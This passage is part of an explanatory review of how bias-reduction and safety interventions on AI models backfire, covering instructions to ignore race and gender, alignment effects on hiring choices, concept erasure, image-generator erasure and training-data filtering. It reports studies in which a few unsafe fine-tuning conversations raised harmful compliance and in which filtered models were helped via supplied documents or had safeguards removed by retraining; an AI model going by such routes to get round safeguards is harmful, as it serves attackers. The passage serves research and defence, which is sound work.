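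| Average distance from the truly blind answer | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would say if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Given a redacted copy after the full text | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, but the first three also partly reduced the average differences between groups, and the redacted copy left no significant difference. Both can be true because an instruction that made "yes" more likely for every applicant by the same amount would create no gap between groups but would still move every answer away from the blind one. Something like this happened when the researchers told the models to ignore race and gender. Both models then said "yes" more readily than they did when blind.

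A "yes" is good for the applicant, so much of this error didn't hurt the people described, but in some cases it did. In one scholarship scenario, Qwen slightly favoured women until Christian and Mazor told it not to discriminate, and then it consistently favoured men. Under a different instruction, GPT-4.1 changed in the opposite direction.

Removing the information worked much better. The researchers let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the original text. When they supplied a properly redacted question and the copy's reply, both models mostly adopted the reply, and no group had a significant advantage. The models were less reliable on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24 percent of the time, and in a third of those cases its question still contained gendered pronouns.

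This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found harm in making models ignore groups, but the two studies define a correct answer differently. Christian and Mazor chose decisions for which they define the fair answer as the blind one, while half of Wang and colleagues' questions cannot be answered correctly without knowing the group. A redacted copy would be useless for the question about the hijab. Christian and Mazor note that knowing certain facts can sometimes make a decision fairer. Both studies found that a short instruction to be unbiased moved the models away from the answers the researchers considered correct.

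### Reports that a model sets aside

A model that ignores race, whether by instruction or habit, can also end up ignoring the person. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a game about two urns, one filled mostly with red chips and the other mostly with blue. A simulated participant draws a chip from one of the urns and reports its colour, truthfully 80 percent of the time. The model, which doesn't know that figure, has to judge which urn is in use and state how reliable it considers the participant. A reliability of 0.5 means that the model gives the report no weight. Only the description of the participant changes.

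At its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna gave Black participants a trust rating of exactly 0.5 in 46 percent of sessions, compared with 9 percent for white participants. It often wrote that it did not use race. In the other sessions, where it did assess the participant, its average trust rating was slightly higher for Black participants (0.85) than for white ones (0.81). Over all sessions, the average was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones, so Black participants' reports counted for less although they were equally accurate. An auditor who looked only at the sessions with an assessment would have concluded that the model favoured Black participants.

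This result is closer to a backfire than the word associations are, because the person described loses something measurable. But the setting is still a game, and the result doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger model from the same company, set aside white participants' reports somewhat more often than Black participants', and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never set any aside.

Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant made matters worse, as instructions had in Christian and Mazor's study. Luna then disregarded 63 to 93 percent of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Giving the model a way to check the reports worked better. Arnold and colleagues extended the game to twelve rounds, scored each stated reliability, and revealed after every round whether the report was true. In four of the five model settings, the gap in trust between Black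 and white participants fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

### Hiring decisions after alignment

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found that aligned models gave more weight to these traits when choosing between job candidates, rather than judging on qualifications alone. They generated résumés for 177 American occupations, each stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status, and had each of 29 models make 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates.

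| Candidates, compared with equally qualified others | Aligned models select them | Human employers respond favourably |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black | 9% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled | 6% less often | 41% less often |

The figures for employers come from a review of experiments in which researchers sent out fictitious applications.

Ten of the aligned models had a matching base model. In these pairs, alignment increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disability by 152 percent. The percentages are large partly because the base models had almost no preferences of any kind. For women, the figures imply that the advantage rose from under 3 percent to over 13 percent.

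Alignment also made the weight that the models gave to each qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Base models choose almost at random, while aligned models respond more strongly to everything in the résumé. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained only a little importance, and disability lost some because its weight became only about 2.5 times as large. A disabled candidate could therefore offset the penalty with less extra education or experience than before. The title is accurate about the absolute effects, but it makes the change for disabled candidates sound worse than it was.

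Some résumés omitted work history, which also hid the skills a candidate would have shown in past jobs. Aligned models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than other candidates for the omission. The base models showed no such pattern, so alignment appears to have introduced it. An employer who hides work histories to give newcomers a fair chance could put these groups at a relative disadvantage.

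Deleting the demographic block would help disabled candidates, whom it currently puts at a disadvantage, and would remove the advantage it gives women and Black candidates. Whether that makes hiring fairer depends on whether one sees the advantage as a bias or as a counterweight to discrimination elsewhere.

The hiring results are compatible with *Aligned but Blind*. Sun and colleagues found that alignment weakened the racial meaning of an ambiguous word, whereas the résumés stated race outright. Names signal race almost as clearly, and when Sun and colleagues tested names, the aligned model also tended to favour Black people, as did both models in Christian and Mazor's study. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, which always name the groups, also provide no evidence that alignment makes models blind in general. Instruction tuning (a central part of alignment) raised both DiffAware and CtxtAware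 scores in all five models they could compare with a base version, though this may be partly because the models got better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The hiring study conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' account. A model that falls back on equal treatment whenever a decision is difficult should not favour women over equally qualified men, yet every aligned model in the study did. The format may explain part of this conflict, because Zhang and colleagues' questions offer "the same" as an answer, while the hiring task forces a choice between two people. Models may choose equal treatment when it is one of the answers but still weigh gender when they have to pick someone. Adding a "no preference" option to the hiring task would test this.

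## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representations

Telling a model to ignore gender leaves gender in its activations, where it can still affect the answer. Concept erasure edits the activations to remove the concept. Typically, a neural network turns a CV or an X-ray into a list of several hundred numbers, the edit changes those numbers, and a simple classifier turns the edited numbers into a decision.

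Erasing a concept can make a classifier worse for everyone (a general loss of ability) or worse for the people whose attribute it hides (a backfire). Researchers have measured general losses much more often. The evidence that erasure harms protected groups is limited and comes from theory and benchmarks rather than decisions about real people.

### A concept as a direction

Each list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. The weights define a direction in the space, and only a point's position along that direction affects the result. If a linear classifier can tell women's biographies from men's, moving all the points to the same position along its direction makes the classifier give every biography the same label.

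Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this idea into a method called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict gender, take its weights *w*, and subtract from each point *x* the part that lies along *w*:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Here w·x is the classifier's weighted sum. It is now zero for every point, so every point lies in the classifier's null space, the set of points where the sum is zero. A new classifier can usually still find traces of gender along another direction, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

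"Null It Out" tested a method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, then removes the information the classifier used. The test was on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Before erasure, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with masculine associations from words with feminine ones. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, about the same as guessing. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in nonlinear ways, still reached 85 percent, so much of the information remained in a form that linear classifiers can't use.

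### An exact solution

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations. For the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier does no better on the real data than it would if each example were replaced by its group's average. If the groups share one average, the replaced examples are all identical, so the classifier can only give them the same answer.

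The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation over everybody. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and no longer correlate with each other. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, which is a single direction if the concept has two values. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, this one achieves the guarantee with the smallest average squared change. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it is exact only for the data used to fit the formula.

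### Less bias at a small cost

Both teams tested their methods on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their online biographies. They measured bias as the average gap, across 28 professions, between the classifier's accuracy for women and for men in the same profession. A gap of 0.2 means the two accuracy rates typically differ by 20 percentage points.

| Method and text representation | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
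|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| Nullspace projection, BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier refitted afterwards | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

With LEACE, the gap between women and men on BERT, an early language model, fell by more than half, while accuracy fell by only two points. With word counts, accuracy rose. These are the best results for erasure, but refitting the classifier brought back about two thirds of the lost bias. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises women and men across the whole population, while the gap is measured within each profession. A smaller gap also doesn't show that women gained, because it shrinks just as much if the classifier gets worse at recognising men's professions.

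Erasing a concept lowered accuracy more when the concept correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to label tweets as happy or sad, and varied the share of happy tweets that came from Black users. At 50 percent, erasing race lowered accuracy by one point. At 80 percent, it lowered accuracy from 84 to 67 percent, while the gap between Black and white users fell from 0.45 to 0.15. The drop is in overall accuracy, and the figures don't show which group lost more.

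### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a hospital is looking for trained nurses among 100 women and 100 men. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men have the training. A model represents each person with two numbers. The first measures training and averages 1 for trained people and 0 for the rest, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is 1 for women and 0 for men. A classifier that ignores the second number and selects everyone whose first number is above 0.5 is equally likely to select a woman and a man with the same training.

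The women's average is (0.8, 1) and the men's is (0.2, 0). LEACE has to make these equal, so it moves both to (0.5, 0.5). This subtracts 0.3 from every woman's training number and adds 0.3 to every man's.

| | People | Average training number | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained women | 80 | 1 → 0.7 | 67 | 52 |
| Untrained women | 20 | 0 → −0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Trained men | 20 | 1 → 1.3 | 17 | 19 |
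| Untrained men | 80 | 0 → 0.3 | 13 | 28 |

Fifteen trained women lose their places, and 15 more untrained men get in. The share of correct decisions falls from 84 to 71 percent. Refitting the classifier doesn't help, because the gender number is now the same for everybody and 0.5 is still the best cutoff for the training number. Erasure hurts the group in which the useful quality is more common, so if the hospital were hiring for a job in which 80 of the men and 20 of the women had the training, trained men would lose places instead.

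Deleting the gender number would have left the training number intact. Erasure changes it too, because training is a proxy for gender and the guarantee requires removing anything a linear classifier could use to guess gender, including legitimate information.

Erasure has also added information about gender where there was none. Trained women and trained men used to have the same average training number, but now the women average 0.7 and the men 1.3, so someone who knows that a person is trained can use the number to guess their gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the task and the attribute correlate, a linear score that still carries information about the task cannot have equal averages for women and men both overall and among people with the same training. The paper proves a matching result for nonlinear scores that are fully independent of the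 attribute, so a better eraser would not avoid this trade-off.

### When the probe picks the wrong direction

Nullspace projection depends on a probing classifier, or probe, trained to detect the concept in the activations. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that the direction a probe learns can mix the concept with the task, even if the concept's own signal would be enough to classify every example perfectly. Their proof covers probes trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest points. If the task signal also separates those nearest points, giving it some weight widens the margin.

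Suppose a probe for gender gives the gender signal a weight of 2 and the nursing signal a weight of 1 instead of 0. A woman and a man both have a nursing signal of 1, and their gender signals are 3 and −3. After one projection, the woman's nursing signal is −0.4 and the man's is 2. A classifier that selects everybody with a nursing signal above zero selected both of them before the erasure, but now rejects the woman. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't repair this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activations.

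Researchers tested the theory by training classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not learn to rely on it and erasing it should have changed nothing. They used two sets of tweets, one with the author's gender as the concept and one with race. When the concept correlated with the task, erasing it left accuracy below 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. Classifiers this close to chance are of little use to anybody, so the loss of ability was general.

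A developer might stop erasing a concept as soon as accuracy starts to drop, but this can leave the model relying on the concept more than before. Kumar and colleagues showed this with a classifier that had to spot number words in artificial sentences, where the concept to be erased was sentence length. In one test, the task and concept labels agreed for 80 percent of the sentences. When accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

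They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to make a probe for the concept fail. In a task about contradictions between sentences, this made a classifier that had not relied on negation words start using them. It did not significantly reduce classifiers' reliance on gender or race in the tweets, so there the method failed but did not backfire. The experiments confirm that erasure can increase a model's use of an unwanted concept, but they showed this only for sentence length and negation, not for protected attributes.

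### How much better methods help

Some of this damage came from the repeated rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. LEACE likewise removes only what its guarantee requires.

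The remaining loss depends on the direction removed. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that all projections that remove the same direction give the same predictions if the developer then refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice of projection matters more when the classifier stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model.

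Holstege and colleagues showed that erasing a gender stereotype can also remove factual information about gender. They had Llama models complete sentences about people's jobs with "he" or "she". Some jobs carry a stereotype, like "plumber", while others state a gender, like "waitress". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a one-unit rise in a job's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. The erasure method LEACE reduced this to 0.88, close to the value of 1 that would mean no effect. But LEACE also reduced the effect of factual gender from 19.0 to 7.7, which is a general loss of ability. The researchers' own method, which preserves the activations' correlation with a chosen task, lowered it only to 13.4 and removed the stereotype just as well.

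Other recent methods also try to hide a concept from neural networks. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that this does less damage in more capable models, whose activations keep different concepts further apart. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also reports a better trade-off than earlier methods. The conflict that He and colleagues prove still applies to both methods.

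### Hiding a chest tube

He and colleagues also come closest to measuring harm to the people erasure was meant to protect. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and imagined that the hospital wanted to share the images' activations so that others could train detectors for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In this scenario, the hospital also wanted to hide which patients had a chest tube, because a tube reveals past invasive treatment. About 88 percent of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without.

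The table shows how often a linear detector ranks an image with a collapsed lung above one with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Image with a collapsed lung | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

The patients whose history the hospital wanted to hide lose the most, as the trained nurses did. Part of their original score came from a shortcut, because detectors learn to look for the tube itself, but that can't explain why they end up so far below the patients without a tube. The harm would be easy to avoid, though, since a small neural network trained on the same erased activations lost only 0.021 overall. Patients with a tube are also already being treated, and nobody used these detectors in patient care.

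The erasure did not fully protect the patients' privacy either. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect a tube with a score of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. In an exploratory analysis of a simulated attack, another published method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes, backfired. It raised a neural-network attacker's score by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. As in the nursing example, this happened because most of the difference between the two groups reflects the collapsed lung, so subtracting it pushes apart patients who have the same diagnosis.

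The last column of the table shows a remedy from He and colleagues, who changed LEACE to remove only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. This reduced the linear detector's overall loss from 0.176 to 0.042, while the attacker who knew the diagnosis scored about the same as with the original LEACE. In the nursing example, this version would leave the training number unchanged, but it doesn't hide what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

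Ordinary LEACE does little damage when correlations are weak. He et al. tested it on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The part of the loss that came from comparing people across groups averaged 0.011 to 0.014. It was about three times as large in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

### Erasure in image generators

Developers also erase concepts from text-to-image models, usually to keep them from producing an artist's style, a celebrity's face, a logo or nudity. These models encode the prompt, and layers called cross-attention use that encoding to guide the image. Some methods edit the weights of those layers so that the name of the unwanted concept produces something unrelated. Others fine-tune the model until it stops producing the concept.

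Erasing one concept often damages similar ones. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. When the model was asked for objects resembling the erased one, an automatic classifier recognised the requested object in 85.0 percent of pictures before erasure and in 64.3 to 82.7 percent afterwards, depending on the method. A model that had lost koalas, for example, also had trouble with tree kangaroos. For artists whose style resembled the erased artist's, the recognition rate fell from 69.0 percent to between 22.8 and 61.0 percent.

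Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, found the same pattern across 206 concepts, and also found that an erased concept often came back when the prompt described it without naming it. One method removed objects from 98.6 percent of pictures when the prompt named them, but from only 70.5 percent when it described them at length. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports similar damage to neighbouring concepts, and Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, found that some methods score poorly when erasure and preservation are scored together. Newer methods may do better. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a better balance between erasure and preservation for celebrities, artistic styles and commercial characters. All of these losses are general and affect anyone who wants pictures the model can no longer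 make.

Wei and colleagues also looked for changes in how the models depict groups. They generated pictures of "a person" and measured how much more these resembled pictures of a man than of a woman, and of white people than of Black and Asian people. A score of zero means the pictures resembled both sides of the comparison equally.

| Score | Original model | After erasure with ESD |
|---|---|---|
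| Towards men over women | 0.005 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| Towards white over Black people | 0.031 | 0.024 to 0.028 |
| Towards white over Asian people | 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.021 |

Wei and colleagues tested five methods, including ESD, and the ranges cover the five kinds of concept they erased. They write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but these ethnicity scores stayed the same or fell. Another method, FMN, reduced the gender score, and the other three had mixed effects. The changes are tiny, and similarity between pictures indirectly measures how a model portrays people, so this is weak evidence that erasure harms any group.

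Most of the erased concepts were also objects, logos and art styles, which have little to do with gender or ethnicity. If the nursing example generalizes, the risk should be greater for concepts that correlate with a group. If a model's training pictures link nudity with women more than with men, erasing nudity could also damage ordinary pictures of women. Wei and colleagues did erase sexual content, but their scores don't measure whether pictures of women got worse.

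## Filtering harmful text out of training data

Data filtering keeps chosen text out of a model's training, whereas concept erasure edits what the model has already learned. Developers filter to stop models from producing abuse and, more recently, from learning how to make weapons. A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to use software to choose which ones to remove.

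The simplest filter is a word list. It removes every document that contains a listed word, whatever the word means there, so a list with "sex" on it removes pornography but also advice on sexual health. A classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. One widely used classifier, Perspective, gives scores from 0 to 1 and was trained on online comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) applied Perspective to a large collection of web pages and found that a threshold of 0.95 removed 2 percent of the text, while a threshold of 0.3 removed 39 percent.

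### Text by and about minorities

That collection, known as C4, was originally filtered using a word list first meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter and found that it had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. The removed documents were longer than average and held about a fifth of all the text.

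Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were mostly sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was most likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage.

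To find out whose writing the filter removed, they used a model that guesses the dialect of a text.

| Most likely dialect | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its estimates for web pages are rough, but error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. African American English made up only 0.07 percent of the documents that remained. Without the word list, the share would still have been only about 0.11 percent, so most of the shortage was already present in the web pages that reached this filter.

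Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to work poorly for these groups, but they did not train any to check. Detoxified models do work less well for them, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. Further training on nontoxic text raises perplexity more for African American English, and for text that mentions minority identities, than for white-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widens the gap. Members of these groups are frequent targets of the abuse that detoxification is supposed to prevent, so the loss in performance falls on some of the people it was meant to protect. Whether detoxification harms them overall depends on how much abuse it spares them, which perplexity doesn't measure.

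### Recognising abuse

A model also needs some knowledge of harm for safety tasks such as flagging an abusive message or warning a user. Longpre and colleagues tested whether filtering makes models worse at such tasks. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. They trained each model a little further on labelled examples of hate speech and other offensive language, then tested how well it recognised new examples.

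The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. Removing the least toxic documents instead of the most toxic gave the best results on every recognition test. Filtering out toxic text at a threshold of 0.3 also lowered scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity by an average of 2.7 percent.

Heavy filtering leaves less text to learn from, which could explain some of these losses. In a second experiment, which helps separate the two effects, the researchers removed one source at a time from another collection, the Pile, and compared each resulting model with one trained on all of it.

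| Source removed | Share of the data | Change in recognising toxicity | Change in producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (varied web pages) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | −0.4% | +0.8% |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | 0.0% | −1.2% |

Filtering out the academic papers removed almost twice as much text as filtering out the books, yet recognition did not get worse, so the content of the removed text evidently matters more than the amount. Books contain more profanity and sexual material than most other sources and are also among the best written.

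The losses in recognition are small. Training without OpenWeb lowered the score on the hardest test from 84.1 to 82.5. Such losses would harm the targets of abuse only if a platform built its moderation system from the filtered model, and it could use an unfiltered one instead. But the losses persisted even after every model had been trained on labelled examples of abuse, so a developer can't count on later training to make up for them.

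### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge a filter by the model that results after alignment. Few people now use base models directly, and a model trained on more abusive text might be easier to align.

Their reasoning starts from the directions that represent concepts in a network's activations. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

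Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction of length 1. The measure is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Suppose a developer reduces toxicity by moving the activations 10 units along the toxicity direction. The edit also moves them 8 units along the direction for informal speech if the two directions have an overlap of 0.8, but only 2 units if the overlap is 0.2.

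The researchers first trained a tiny network to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as they added examples of it. They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25 percent of each version's data.

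In these larger models, the researchers trained linear probes for toxicity rather than measuring entanglement directly. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the one trained with none, and they reached high accuracy in more parts of the network. This is consistent with a clearer internal direction for toxicity, but the evidence is indirect.

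The effect on detoxification was much larger. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan text, which gave the best results. Each cell gives the C4-only model's figure first. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Detoxification method | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
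|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |

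Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction during generation. Without detoxification, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic with every method in the table.

The same amount of steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, so the fairest comparison is between settings with a similar loss. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss. The advantage was less consistent at higher strengths. With medium steering, the 4chan model had almost the same loss and RealToxicityPrompts toxicity as the clean model with strong steering, but it was much less toxic on ToxiGen.

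ToxiGen's toxic prompts target 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. When the finished model was detoxified by steering, leaving 4chan text out of the training data made its output about these groups more toxic. Without steering, leaving the text out made the output less toxic, and people who download a model's weights can skip the steering. The result also comes from small models and one extreme source, and Li and colleagues found that steering worked less well when 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

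### Unsafe examples and better-aimed filters

Other experiments show that a small amount of unsafe data can make a model more harmful. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) further trained three existing models on 10,000 harmless conversations, with and without 66 to 97 unsafe ones mixed in. In the unsafe conversations, an assistant complied with a harmful request, for example by explaining how to persuade people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. The unsafe conversations made up less than 1 percent of the data, but adding them raised the rate of fully harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and test.

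The researchers then tried to find and remove the unsafe conversations. Their best method, LESS, looks for training examples that would change the model's weights much as known unsafe examples would. The table shows how often the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, fully complied with a harmful request.

| Test | Harmless data only | With unsafe examples | After removing the 30 most suspicious examples |
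|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 32.0% | 40.7% | 22.7% |
| XSTest | 62.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 56.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |

Across all three models, removal with LESS lowered the rate in eight of the nine combinations, whereas removal with Wildguard, an ordinary safety classifier, lowered it in five and raised it in two.

Developers often include examples of an assistant refusing a toxic request in training data, and these look much like the unsafe examples. When Jiao and colleagues added such refusals to the data, LESS became much worse at singling out the unsafe examples. For the largest model, its detection score fell from 0.63 to 0.37 (a score of 1 would mean it ranked every unsafe example above every safe one). Wildguard's score hardly changed. A developer who relied on LESS could therefore delete the examples that teach a model to refuse.

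These results are compatible with Li and colleagues'. The forum posts showed a model what abuse looks like, and the researchers later corrected its behaviour, whereas the unsafe conversations showed an assistant obeying harmful requests and no correction followed. Whether it is better to remove a harmful text therefore depends on what the model learns from it and what training comes later.

A developer can also keep toxic text in the data and train the model not to produce it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data contributed to toxic output, and penalised the model for predicting the worst 2 percent. They had each model continue each prompt 25 times and recorded the highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1. For a model with a billion parameters, the average was 0.59 without any filter, 0.46 with a word-list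 filter, 0.38 with a toxicity-classifier filter and 0.12 with the penalty.

Ordinary filters reduce toxic output, but the penalty reduced it much further. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. Using the penalty in a later round of training, after the model had learned from ordinary text, avoided nearly all of this increase. Coalson and colleagues mainly measured what the models wrote. Toxic words had almost no probability at any layer of the penalised network, so it is unclear whether such a model could still recognise abuse as well as an ordinary one.

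### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Abuse is common in ordinary writing, but detailed knowledge of how to make a biological weapon comes from a small body of specialist text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could keep such knowledge out of models whose weights anyone can download. Users can usually undo the safeguards that developers add at the end of training by training these models for a few hundred more steps.

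The filter combines a list of terms, such as "pathogen", with a classifier. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms stay in the data without further checks. These make up more than 90 percent of the documents, so the slower classifier has to process only the rest. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. In the later part of the training data, the list flagged 9.4 percent of documents, and the classifier classified nearly half of these as harmless. A filter that used only the list would have deleted those too, much as C4's filter deleted pages on medicine and law.

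The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, then tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons, chosen to be harmless in themselves. On a stricter version of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

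O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. For biology, they tested this with high-school and college questions but excluded virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring unrelated abilities, but doctors and patients would be most likely to notice a loss in those subjects. The study shows that filtering can protect potential victims of an attack with little loss of general ability, but it does not show how filtering affects people with legitimate questions close to the filtered material.

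The filtered models could still answer correctly when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. An attacker with the right documents could therefore get the model's help in using them. Another method, applied after training, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. It blocked this attack but failed when the attacker also retrained the model.

### Knowledge and tendencies

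O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress knowledge but not tendencies. This would explain why filtering worked so well for them when other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Knowledge of a laboratory technique consists of precise facts found in few documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to work out the facts. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, requires no special facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. The model may need examples of such behavior in its training data to learn to resist it.

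O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits most of the evidence. The recognition tests and the 4chan experiment both concern a tendency, and in both the models benefited from seeing bad text. But O'Brien and colleagues also count going along with harmful requests as a tendency, and Jiao and colleagues reduced it by removing a few dozen training examples. Removing text can evidently work for a tendency too, if the text demonstrates the behaviour itself and comes late in training.

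Deciding how to respond to a dangerous question also takes knowledge, as the earlier example of the child who swallowed poison suggests.

### Removing medicine one word at a time

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied what a model can still do in a field it never learned. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove all medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology.

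A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, although a page on farming may contain two sentences about vaccines. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens. A small classifier labeled each token using the words on both sides, because "virus" is a medical term in one article and a computer security term in another. They tried two ways of withholding the medical tokens. Masking let the model read them as context but kept it from learning to predict them. Removal replaced them with a neutral placeholder, so the model never saw them.

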